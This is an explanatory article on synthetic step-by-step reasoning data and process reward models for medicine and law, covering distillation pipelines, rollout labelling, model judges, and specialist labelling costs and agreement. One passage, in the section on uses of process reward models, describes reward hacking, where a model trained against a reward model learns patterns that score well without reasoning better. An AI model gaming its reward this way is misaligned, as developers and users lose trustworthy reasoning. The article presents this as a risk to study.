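# Synthetic step-level data as a substitute for scarce specialist annotation

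## What is step-level data, and why are specialists' labels scarce?

Step-level data are language-model training data that set out how to get from a question to an answer one step at a time, often with a judgement of each step. Developers use them to teach models to reason and to train other models to detect bad reasoning. Most educated adults can write or check the steps in school mathematics, but medicine, law, finance and engineering require a specialist, someone professionally qualified in the field, and few specialists have time for this work. Developers therefore often have models write the steps, judge them, or both, which produces synthetic step-level data. How far these data can replace specialists' annotations is an open question, and most of the direct evidence comes from medicine.

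### Traces, steps and labels

Take an invented case. A 61-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour. His electrocardiogram (ECG) shows ST elevation, a sign of heart muscle starved of blood, in leads II, III and aVF. His chest X-ray is normal. What is the most likely diagnosis? A model writes:

1. Sudden crushing chest pain at this age could mean a heart attack, a clot in the lung, or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery).
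2. The ECG shows ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, which face the lower wall of the heart.
3. The chest X-ray is normal, so aortic dissection is ruled out.
4. ST elevation in those leads, with this pain, fits a blocked artery to the lower wall.
5. The most likely diagnosis is an inferior myocardial infarction, a heart attack of the lower wall.

The whole list is a trace: a written chain of reasoning from a question to an answer. Each numbered line is a step.

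The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong. A normal film makes dissection less likely but doesn't rule it out. The mistake matters here because a dissection can block a coronary artery and produce this same ECG, so a physician who relied on step 3 might give a clot-dissolving drug to a man with a torn aorta.

A final-answer label records only whether the last line matches the known answer, and for this trace it is "correct". A step label is a judgement on one step, usually "correct" or "erroneous". The five steps in this trace would get correct, correct, erroneous, correct, correct. A computer with an answer key can produce final-answer labels for a million traces overnight, but labelling step 3 requires someone who knows what a chest X-ray can miss.

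Models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often correct answers came from traces with at least one bad step. They trained one model on its own traces, keeping only those that reached the known answer (a practice called answer filtering), and another on solutions written by people. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among correct answers, however, 19.8% of the filtered model's traces contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. One of the bad traces doubled a daily count of face masks because there are "2 days in a day", and still arrived at the correct total.

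Grade-school arithmetic is also an easy case for using answer checks in place of step checks. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking answers also catches many wrong steps. They expect this to hold less in other domains. A model that makes a wrong step is much more likely to still reach the right answer when it picks a diagnosis from five options than when it works out a sum.

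### Two uses for the same trace

A developer can put the chest-pain trace into training in either of two ways, and the flaw in step 3 has opposite effects.

One way is imitation, in which the developer trains a student model to reproduce the trace token by token. This is called distillation when another model (the teacher) wrote the trace. The student also learns to write the false exclusion, because this kind of training treats step 3 like any other step.

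The other way is to use the trace and its step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a trace. Step 3 is then the most useful line in the trace because it is a plausible error with the right label. Imitation requires sound traces, but a PRM can be trained on traces of any quality if the labels are right. A synthetic source may therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for the other.

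A PRM is itself a language model. It reads the question and the trace, and at the end of each step it outputs a probability that the step is correct. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual training objective, a cross-entropy loss summed over the labelled steps:

loss = −Σ [ y · log r + (1 − y) · log(1 − r) ]

Here y is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for one labelled erroneous, and r is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. The loss is computed only at step boundaries. Suppose a half-trained PRM gives the first three steps of the chest-pain trace probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80. The two correct steps add 0.02 and 0.03 to the loss. Step 3, the false exclusion, adds 1.61, which is −log 0.20, so nearly all of the update goes towards lowering the scores of step 3 and similar steps.

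The simplest use of a trained PRM is ranking. A model writes many traces for one question, the PRM scores them, and the developer keeps the best. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) multiplies the step probabilities to get one score per trace, so a single bad step can give the whole trace a low score. Step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95 multiply to 0.08, while a trace with 0.95 at all five steps gets 0.77. Choosing among many solutions per problem, the paper's PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of hard school mathematics. It did better than both a majority vote and a reward model trained on final-answer labels.

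Developers also use PRMs in search, where the PRM scores unfinished traces and the program drops the weak branches, and as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. Of these uses, reinforcement learning is the most vulnerable to errors in the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained against a PRM can learn patterns that score well without reasoning any better, which researchers call reward hacking. If the PRM's labels came from people or models who accept a normal film as ruling out dissection, this training would reward that mistake.

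### Stopping at the first error

In practice a labeller rarely judges all five steps. Under the first-error convention, the labeller marks steps correct until one fails, marks that one erroneous, and stops. The chest-pain trace would yield three labels, and steps 4 and 5 would have none. (Uesato and colleagues filled in the remainder automatically as incorrect, because their label meant that all the steps *so far* were correct.)

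The convention is reasonable. Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with final-answer labels. They also wanted to keep labelling costs down, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already amounts to looking for its first mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues add that the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous after an error. Step 5, for example, is true of the patient, but the argument leading to it has a gap.

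Labelling steps only up to the first mistake suits algebra better than medicine. In algebra, each line usually depends on the one above, so labelling the lines after a mistake adds little. A physician who considers four possible diagnoses makes four fairly separate judgements, so a labeller who stops at the first bad one would miss it if the physician dangerously ruled out a second diagnosis later.

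### Mathematics, labelled by hand

Human annotators made the early step labels. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They then removed about a fifth of the data, which came from annotators who agreed too little with the others or from problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

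Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, then did the same on a far larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering cases such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work to catch labellers whose quality slipped.

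To make the best use of labellers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution must contain an error that the PRM missed. The method requires an answer key, and it skips correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. The same rule would normally have excluded the chest-pain trace from labelling.

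Even OpenAI found human labels too expensive for some of its experiments. To compare training methods under controlled conditions, Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model (PRM) to label the data for smaller ones, so the project best known for its human step labels also used synthetic ones. Others have since replaced human labellers entirely, either by counting how often continuations from a step reach the known answer or by prompting a model to judge each step.

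### Why the method does not carry over

A 30-question screening test can find people able to check school mathematics, but it can't supply annotators with specialist training, such as cardiologists. Even for grade-school arithmetic, the up-front cost of recruiting annotators with enough domain expertise was one reason Uesato and colleagues kept to a single dataset.

Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals for AI developers, advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026). The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to Mercor's own compilation of salary data. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reported offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

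These are advertised rates, and they vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a December 2026 tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, found that the median rate for medical and nursing work ran from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, and for law from $20 to $141. Some of the spread probably reflects platforms hiring in different countries, and the medical category mixes nurses with physicians. The figures given for Mercor's average also vary. Mercor puts it at $91 an hour on one page of its site, Dagens PS found $111 on another, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said about $125.

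These numbers are also an imperfect guide to the price of a step label, because the contractors mostly do related work rather than label steps. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes an emergency physician who gives a model realistic cases and corrects anything unsafe in its replies, and experts who grade responses against rubrics they have written. Checking every line of a trace could easily take longer than grading its conclusion.

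If a physician could judge one step a minute, labeling a medical dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 13,300 hours, or between six and seven years of full-time work for one person. At Mercor's advertised rates, it would cost roughly $1.5 million to $3.3 million. A large AI company can afford that (Mercor says it pays its contractors over $4 million a day), but a hospital research group cannot. The money would also pay for only one judgment of each step, and the physicians would have to be matched to the steps by specialty, because a dermatologist is not qualified to check a cardiologist's reasoning.

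Labelling one step a minute is probably optimistic, too. A school problem is a few lines long, but a hospital record or a contract may run to hundreds of pages, which the labeller has to search to check a step. For example, "the patient has no history of bleeding" can be false because of one line in an old discharge letter.

Foody says demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can deliver, Dagens PS reports. He sells the service, and his figure compares demand with his own company's capacity, so it is weak evidence of how many willing physicians exist. But it is consistent with other signs that top experts are scarce. Fast Company Middle East quotes someone in the business who now sometimes seeks out "named individuals" because so few people in the world meet the standard.

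High pay does not guarantee careful work either. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor said that her project's client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that the platform withheld pay for overruns. In Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI. Labels bought at a specialist's rate may therefore be synthetic without the people who use them knowing.

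### When the qualified disagree

Even with enough money and specialists, two physicians may label the same step differently. One might mark step 3 of the chest-pain trace as an error, while the other accepts it because they read "ruled out" as colleagues' loose way of saying a diagnosis is unlikely.

Raters disagreed even about grade-school arithmetic. The 11.4% rate of bad traces that Uesato and colleagues reported for the model trained on human solutions is an average over raters. The rate was 4.8% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 18.0% counting errors that either saw. For their best model, these rates were 0.0% and 6.8%, so its raters did not agree on a single faulty trace. The researchers settled disputes in their validation data themselves. In a specialist field, settling disputes takes another specialist, and how often physicians agree on steps has to be measured.

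The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the share of items on which two raters agree. E is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own overall rates of "correct" and "erroneous". Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two physicians label the same 100 steps, and each marks 10 as erroneous. They agree that 4 steps are erroneous and 84 are correct, and they disagree on the other 12. P is therefore 0.88, but much of that agreement could be chance, because each physician calls 90% of steps correct. E is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. Kappa better reflects how little they agree about errors, since both marked only 4 of the 16 steps that at least one of them thought erroneous.

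Kappa depends on how common errors are in the sample. If both physicians had marked half the steps as erroneous, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76, so values from datasets with different error rates are hard to compare. A high kappa also doesn't mean the labels are correct. Two physicians who both wrongly believe that a normal chest X-ray excludes a dissection will give step 3 the same incorrect label.

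## How do stronger models write worked reasoning for a specialist field?

Developers who cannot pay specialists to write traces often turn to distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes traces for thousands or millions of questions in the field, software discards those that fail a check, and the student model trains on the rest. Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) built a set of 370,000 medical traces this way in *ReasonMed*. Their pipeline is a useful example because it includes almost every stage of the process.

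### From exam questions to a trained student

Exams are the easiest source of questions because they come with answer keys. Sun and colleagues took about 195,000 questions from public medical benchmarks, 94% of them from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

Developers who need more questions than that use models to write them. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) trained small medical models for laptops and phones on about 10.2 million synthetic rows. About 8.1 million of the questions came from an existing synthetic collection. Another medical model, Fleming-R1-32B, wrote the remaining 2.1 million from health pages on the web. The researchers instructed it to ignore each page's details and use the page only as inspiration for topics, so an accurate page did not guarantee an accurate question.

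The developer then picks a teacher model. Vitabile and colleagues compared three and chose Baichuan-M3-235B, a large medical model that averaged 74.8% on seven multiple-choice tests, about two points more than the others. To see whether the choice affected the student, they trained one student on Baichuan's traces, one on traces from another teacher, Fleming, and one on a mixture, all for the same 170,000 questions. The three students scored within 0.41 points of each other on the multiple-choice tests, but the choice of teacher mattered much more on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that models grade against criteria written by physicians. Baichuan's student scored 71.0 there and Fleming's scored 59.5.

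The mixture scored 60.0 on HealthBench, no better than Fleming alone. Sun and colleagues still used three teachers, reasoning that each answered different questions correctly. Each teacher wrote three traces per question at different temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words), giving nine traces per question and about 1.75 million in all. The researchers prompted the teachers to write six steps, from restating the question and picking out the key clinical details to eliminating options and explaining the final choice.

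The next step is answer filtering, which in its simplest form needs only a program and the answer key. *MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave its teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four tries at each question and kept the first trace with the right answer. Retries keep hard questions in the data that would otherwise drop out, but they also let in lucky guesses. Random guessing among five options would produce at least one right answer in four tries 59% of the time.

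Sun and colleagues used a stricter filter. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, checked the answer and also looked for missed clinical details, options left unanalysed and factual errors, and it gave a reason for each rejection. What happened next depended on how many of the nine traces passed:

- With five or more, the same model picked the best two.
- With two to four, it picked the best two, and GPT-4o-mini then revised them using the recorded reasons for rejection.
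- With one or none, OpenAI's o1 corrected the reasoning or wrote it from scratch.

On a sample of 1,000 questions, the revisions raised the average quality score from 7.37 to 8.17 out of 10. But GPT-4o gave those scores, and a smaller model from the same family wrote the revisions. Qwen2.5-72B was also one of the three teachers, so it was evaluating some of its own output, and a factual error built into it could pass both stages.

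Some developers show the teacher the answer first. Liu, Shu and colleagues, who trained Fleming-R1, gave a teacher each question with its known answer and asked for the reasoning that connects them (*Scaling is Not All You Need*, 2026). This produces a trace for every question, however hard, but it makes filtering traces by their final answer almost useless, because a teacher that has the answer will rarely reach a different one. In the chest-pain case, a teacher given the answer "inferior myocardial infarction" can dismiss aortic dissection for any reason and still give the correct diagnosis.

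Vitabile and colleagues seem not to have used this filter. They kept the question and options from each synthetic item but not the answer key, and their description of the fine-tuning data doesn't mention checking the teacher's answers.

Developers also remove duplicates, both within the training data and between the training data and the tests. Medical datasets overlap, so using only their official training portions doesn't guarantee that test questions are excluded. Vitabile and colleagues found that 157 of their 14,223 test questions matched something in the training corpus, and 125 of those came from a single test. Excluding the matches changed no model's average by more than half a point. However, they compared text strings, a method that would miss questions a model had reworded.

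Finally the student trains on the surviving traces. The objective is to make the teacher's tokens as likely as possible, and Mu and colleagues write it as a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's trace, and P is the probability that the student generates that token after the question and the preceding tokens. The sum runs over every token of every trace.

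Suppose the student has reached the words "aortic dissection is" in step 3 of the chest-pain trace. It gives "less" (as in "less likely") a probability of 0.5 and "ruled" 0.3. The teacher wrote "ruled", so this token adds −log 0.3, or 1.20, to the loss. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of "ruled", which lowers the probability of "less", even though the evidence supports "less" better. Any protection against false steps therefore has to come from the filters or from how the teacher wrote the trace.

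Sun and colleagues also tested how much of the trace a student model needs. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on full traces, one on short summaries of them, and one on both. The model trained on both did best, but the one trained on summaries alone gave competitive results in about a third of the training time. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the medical content rather than the step-by-step form.

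### Writing from statutes and guidelines

In the methods described so far, the facts in a trace come from the teacher's own training. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. GPT-4o was asked for a common treatment for acute respiratory distress syndrome that research has not shown to be effective. The correct answer was inhaled nitric oxide, but GPT-4o's reasoning led it to early steroids, which good evidence supports. Developers try to prevent such errors by giving the teacher a source to work from.

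In law, the obvious source material is the statute. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, gave a model individual sections of German law, including the civil and criminal codes, and had it write questions at four levels of difficulty. The easiest questions asked what a provision says. The second level asked the same thing in a client's words, without naming the section. The third used short scenarios, and the hardest questions combined two or more sections. Every answer had to cite the law and section and rely only on the supplied text. Using only that same text, a second model rejected unanswerable questions, unsupported answers and near-duplicates, which left 23,905 of 31,777 question-answer pairs. The answers are closer to short justifications than to long reasoning traces.

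A citation makes a step easy to check, because a lawyer can go straight to the section. But an answer that follows from one section may still be legally wrong. Courts may have read the section narrowly, or another part of the code may contain an exception. The reviewing model could not catch either problem because it had only the text the generator had. It also accepted all 441 of the multi-section pairs. Bashir and colleagues see this as evidence that the reviewer removes noise without losing rare material, but it could equally mean that the reviewer can't detect errors in the hardest reasoning.

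For medicine, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, started from 178 official guidelines for Brazil's public health system. They used four models to turn about 5.4 million tokens of guideline text into some 70 million tokens of paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions whose answers include step-by-step rationales. They then continued training Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model, on this synthetic text.

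Rewriting a guideline thirteen times gives the student model many chances to learn each dose and criterion, but also gives the teacher models many chances to change one, and the pipeline does not compare the rewritten text with the original. Before the rewriting, the researchers cut each document at 120,000 characters to fit the teachers' input limits. This removed about 38% of the total text, all from the later parts of long guidelines.

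Abonizio and colleagues found that the student's score on open-ended questions rose from 66.3% to 86.3% with four teachers instead of one. The four-teacher corpus was also four times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, and the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the MedPsy result.

### Retrieving documents

A developer can also use a search program to find relevant passages for each question and put them in the model's prompt. A teacher model can write reasoning traces from these passages, and a deployed model can answer from them directly.

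Abonizio and colleagues tested the second use and found that retrieval alone scored higher than distillation alone. The original Qwen model, with no extra training, scored 87.9% on true/false statements and 86.7% on open-ended questions when semantic search supplied passages from the guidelines. Their best trained model scored 83.9% and 85.4% without retrieval. Training still helped, as the trained model reached 94.0% and 93.3% with the same search. But a hospital that mainly wants a model to follow its current guidelines may do better to start with retrieval, especially as guidelines change.

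The results depend heavily on finding the right passage. Replacing the search by meaning with a keyword search lowered the untrained model's score on open-ended questions from 86.7% to 58.2%. A teacher model that writes reasoning traces from retrieved text has the same weakness, and a step can cite a real passage that does not apply to the patient.

### Building traces along a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. The nodes are things such as diseases, symptoms and drugs, and each edge records a relation between two of them. Wu and colleagues used PrimeKG, an existing medical graph, to guide GPT-4o. For each question with a known answer, the process is:

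1. GPT-4o extracts the medical terms from the question and the answer.
2. A program matches each term to a node, with GPT-4o choosing where no close match exists.
3. The program finds the shortest paths from the question's nodes to the answer's nodes.
4. GPT-4o keeps up to three relevant paths for each pair of nodes.
5. GPT-4o writes a trace from the question, the answer and the paths.
6. GPT-4o tries to answer the question from the trace alone, and the program discards the trace if the answer is wrong.

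One example path links difficulty walking to ataxia (loss of coordination), and ataxia to medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The last check kept 32,682 of about 45,000 traces.

The graph ensures that each link in a path is a recorded relation rather than the teacher's invention, but the link may still be the wrong reason for this patient. The shortest path between a symptom and a diagnosis may not be the argument a physician would make, and an edge contains little information about how strongly a finding counts. For example, a graph can connect chest pain to both heart attack and aortic dissection without showing how much a normal X-ray lowers the odds of dissection.

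The matching also loses detail. In the same example, "bilateral optic disc swelling" became the node "abnormality of the optic disc". The broader term leaves out the swelling in both eyes, which suggests raised pressure inside the skull and is an important clue to a tumour. GPT-4o can also add its own sentences around the path, and the final check would not catch a false one as long as the trace still led to the answer.

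Wu and colleagues compared their data with an earlier set of traces that GPT-4o had written without a graph. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 51.2% across eight tests when trained on the graph-based traces, 49.9% when trained on the earlier set, and 45.8% with neither. The graph-based traces led to higher scores than the earlier set on five tests and lower scores on three, including MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam. The graph-based set also had about 12,000 more examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

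Mu and colleagues use a graph differently, building it from the teacher's finished trace. Three other models break the trace into statements of the form "subject, relation, object", and the graph keeps those that at least two of the three extract. The researchers then trim this evidence graph by working backwards from the answer to find the statements that lead to it, and by removing shortcuts. If the graph links A to B, B to C, and A directly to C, they remove the direct link from A to C. Another model turns the full graph back into prose for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the student earns more reward for reproducing the concepts and links in the trimmed graph.

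The vote between the three models shows that they agree on what the trace contains, not that the trace is true. If Gemini wrongly wrote that a normal film rules out dissection, all three would probably extract that statement correctly, and the student would earn a reward for repeating it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a flawed graph can reinforce wrong reasoning.

Another risk is that the extraction prompt tells the models to fill gaps with "clinically essential" steps, such as a biopsy when the text goes straight from a lump to a cancer diagnosis. If two models add the same step, the graph will include it even though it isn't in the text.

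Mu and colleagues checked their traces against the published sources for 1,000 cases. Using a model to make the comparison, they found that the traces included 82% of the key reasoning in the original papers. This check measures what the traces leave out, but not any false statements they add.

### Training a cheaper teacher

Large teacher models are expensive to run, so Ke, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *AQuilt*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write the examples. They used the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to produce most of a 703,000-example training set. From this set, the small model learned to write a question, the reasoning and an answer when given a document and a task type. DeepSeek-V3 then scored about 14,000 of the small model's outputs from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the small model to give such scores itself.

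The small model scores the data it generates for a new field, and the pipeline drops anything rated 1 or 2. If more than 20% of the data scores 2, the pipeline drops only the 1s, because Ke and colleagues reason that the task must be simple. Low scores across a whole task could also mean that the small model writes poor data for it, in which case the rule keeps the data that most needs removing.

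Judged by their answers, students trained on the small model's data did almost the same as students trained on DeepSeek-V3's own data, averaging 51.45 across five tests against 51.47, at about 17% of the cost. One of the tests scored legal essays by how much their wording overlapped with a reference essay, so an essay with the wrong conclusion could still score well if it used similar phrases.

### What the students gained

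| Source | Training data | Student's gain on answers | Specialists who read the training data | What the evaluation scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitabile and colleagues | 10.2 million synthetic rows, plus public exam questions with synthetic traces | 63.1% to 70.5% over seven tests (4B model) | None in the pipeline | Answers; replies against physicians' criteria |
| Sun and colleagues | 370,000 traces | 4.17% above the best earlier model under 10B | None in the pipeline | Answers; whole traces, scored by GPT-4o |
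| Wu and colleagues | 32,682 traces | 45.8% to 51.2% over eight tests (8B) | Physicians from seven specialties, on a sample | Answers; sampled traces |
| Mu and colleagues | About 10,000 cases | 61.6% to 75.4% on MedQA (8B) | None in the pipeline | Answers; whole traces, scored by models |
| Bashir and colleagues | 23,905 question-answer pairs | Gains on all four German-law tests (8B and 12B) | None in the pipeline | Answers |
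| Abonizio and colleagues | About 70 million tokens | 27.9% to 85.4% on open-ended questions (14B) | None in the pipeline | Answers |
| Ke and colleagues | 20,000 examples per task | 39.7 to 51.5 over five tests (7B) | None in the pipeline | Answers |

The case for distillation is strong when models are judged on their answers. The larger MedPsy model, which has 4 billion parameters, matched MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model nearly seven times its size, on the multiple-choice tests. It also beat MedGemma on HealthBench with each of the three grading models. Fine-tuning on the teacher's traces produced all of its gain on HealthBench and 6.2 points of its 7.4-point gain on multiple choice. Reinforcement learning added the other 1.2 points. The Brazilian model outscored GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both of its tests.

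Generating traces with a model also takes much less time than physician annotation. Vitabile and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours to generate their data, which is under three GPU-seconds per trace. A physician who spent one minute on each trace would need about 170,000 hours, or some 85 years of full-time work.

Some of these comparisons favor the student models. Vitabile and colleagues chose their teacher model using the same tests they later reported results on. The Brazilian student had trained on rewritten text from every guideline in the tests, while the larger models it was compared with had to answer without the documents. GPT-5.2 wrote the true/false statements in those tests, so if it misread a guideline, its misreading would count as the correct answer. GPT-4.1 marked the open-ended answers.

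None of the gains in the table measures the quality of individual steps, and Mu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this matters. They compared their student model, MedCEG, with AlphaMed-8B, which was trained by rewarding correct final answers. Both scored 75.41% on MedQA, but three language models rated their reasoning very differently. Across 2,000 correct answers from each, MedCEG averaged 8.64 over five criteria, while AlphaMed scored as low as 0.98 for logical coherence. One of the raters had also helped to build MedCEG's graphs, which may have favoured MedCEG, but human experts who scored 500 outputs from five models were within half a point of the raters' average 73.6% of the time. The choice of raters alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

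## How are steps labelled without a specialist reading each one?

MedCEG and AlphaMed got the same exam score with very different reasoning, so a developer who cares about the reasoning needs labels on the steps. When no specialist is available to write the labels, a program can derive them from the answer key, or a model can judge each step.

### Counting how often a step leads to the answer

Rollout labelling uses the answer key. The method is best known from Math-Shepherd, a 2024 mathematics project by Wang and colleagues. To label step 3 of a trace, a program cuts the trace after step 3 and has a model, the completer, finish it N times from there. It then counts how many of the N endings match the known answer. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, give the two usual ways of turning that count into a label:

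soft label = (continuations that reach the known answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Either label is useful only if sound steps usually lead to the correct answer and bad steps usually don't. Suppose a question is so hard that continuations from a sound step succeed only 20% of the time. With N = 8, all eight fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.17, so about one such step in six gets the hard label "erroneous". Now suppose a bad step leaves the completer guessing at random among four options. At least one of eight guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 0.90, so about nine such steps in ten get the hard label "correct".

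Running more rollouts reduces one of these errors and increases the other. With sixteen rollouts, the sound step fails only 3% of the time, but the ruined step passes 99% of the time. Soft labels don't help either, because they average 0.20 for the sound step and 0.25 for the ruined one.

Lucky guesses are rare in mathematics, where most problems ask for a number or an expression, but specialist datasets rely heavily on multiple-choice exams, which are easier to guess. A developer who wants rollout labels for medicine or law should therefore probably hide the options and have the completer write out its answer. The program that checks the answer then needs a way to match "inferior STEMI" and "inferior myocardial infarction" as the same diagnosis.

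Even with the options hidden, rollouts would label step 3 of the chest-pain trace correct, although it wrongly treats a normal X-ray as ruling out aortic dissection. Nearly every continuation from that step will end in "inferior myocardial infarction", since this is the keyed answer and the step has just eliminated a competing diagnosis. A more careful step that kept dissection as a possibility and recommended a CT scan might even score lower, because some continuations would pursue the dissection. Rollouts measure whether a step helps the completer reach the keyed answer, which false steps can sometimes do.

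The method also takes a lot of computation. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step trace come to 80 completions. OmegaPRM (Luo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Math-Shepherd, reduced the number with binary search. In its simplest form, the search tests the middle step first, then moves later in the trace if any continuation succeeds and earlier if none does. Four tests of eight completions each are enough to find the first failure among ten steps, so the search needs 32 completions instead of 80. But it assumes that continuations succeed before the mistake and fail after it. On a four-option question, every test after the mistake has a 90% chance of sending the search the wrong way.

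### Where rollout labels go wrong

Ding and colleagues measured these errors in mathematics by comparing rollout labels from four small open models with the labels in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 traces in which human experts have marked the first error. They also recorded what they call self-confidence, the share of a model's direct attempts at a question that reach the right answer.

Rollouts wrongly flagged correct steps mostly on questions that the completer rarely solved. They also missed errors or flagged them too late, because a completer can recover from a mistake in the steps it was given and still reach the answer. For the stronger Qwen model, these late flags were concentrated on questions it found easy. Overall, the labels were most accurate on questions the completer was already good at. This is a drawback in specialist fields, where developers most want step labels for the questions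 that models get wrong.

SCAN, the method that Ding and colleagues built on these findings, keeps only questions with high self-confidence. It runs rollouts only on traces with wrong answers, and it softens the labels just before the flagged error, where the true error often lies. For steps up to two places before the flag, the label is:

min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)

If the completer solves a question 80% of the time and four of eight continuations from a step succeed, the label is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. Dividing by the completer's success rate keeps a weak completer from lowering the label of a good step. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

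SCAN saves most of its computation by skipping rollouts for traces with right answers and treating every step in them as correct. In mathematics this mislabels few steps, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, and Ding and colleagues found few hidden errors among the high-confidence traces. In medicine, the chest-pain trace would enter the training data as five correct steps without any check.

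### Asking a model to judge

A model judge reads the trace and labels its steps, so the labels don't depend on a completer's lucky guesses. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one in *VersaPRM* to label traces in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. They took 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice benchmark, and had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 traces for each. After they dropped traces that were too long or had no readable answer, 84,098 remained. The larger Llama-3.1-70B then looked for the first bad step in each trace. It found one in 47,163 traces and none in the other 36,935.

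The judge's prompt included the reference answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. A step is bad if it is false, irrelevant, leads nowhere or is hard to verify, so the judge is told to reject steps that would take "detailed calculations or obscure references" to check. That is a sensible rule against waffle in school problems. In law, though, a correct step may well rest on an obscure reference, because a lawyer's job includes finding little-cited appeal decisions that settle cases.

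Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by reading three traces for each of 30 questions, one that the judge had labelled correct and two that it had labelled incorrect. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "incorrect" ones, and estimate that about 75% of the traces in the dataset have the right labels. They did the check themselves and do not mention involving any lawyers or physicians, and 30 questions across 14 subjects is only about two per subject, so the figures are almost no evidence about the labels in law or health.

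The researchers then ran the judge again without the reference answer and the definitions. Their agreement with it fell from 83% to 7% on the traces it had originally passed, and from 70% to 62% on those it had faulted. The unaided judge must therefore have been finding errors in nearly every trace that the researchers considered sound. Because the researchers removed both aids together, the experiment can't separate the effects of each. If removing the reference answer caused most of the drop, the original judge may largely have been checking whether each trace's final answer matched the reference. It would then be least reliable on traces that reach the right answer through a false step.

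Zeng and colleagues trained a PRM on these labels and tested it mainly by weighted voting. A model writes several traces for a question, and each trace counts as a vote for its answer, weighted by its lowest step score. Suppose nine of 16 traces end in B, each with a lowest score of 0.2, and seven end in C, each with a lowest score of 0.6. A majority vote picks B, but weighted voting picks C by 4.2 to 1.8.

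In law, a plain majority vote over 16 traces got 35.9% of questions right, and weighting the vote by VersaPRM raised this to 43.9%, a gain of 7.9 points. The test has 145 questions, so the gain amounts to eleven or twelve of them. The best mathematics-only PRM, Math-Shepherd, gained 1.3 points. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to another PRM, but its detailed results list it under Math-Shepherd. VersaPRM gained less in engineering (3.6 points) and health (2.1). The mix of subjects seems to matter, because with equal amounts of data in the same question format, a PRM trained on a random sample of all the subjects beat one trained on mathematics alone.

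These gains show that the PRM's scores help pick correct answers, but they don't show that its step labels are correct. A PRM that only recognised plausible legal conclusions would also do well at weighted voting, and training on labels made with access to the answer key could produce such a PRM.

### Judging with the textbook open

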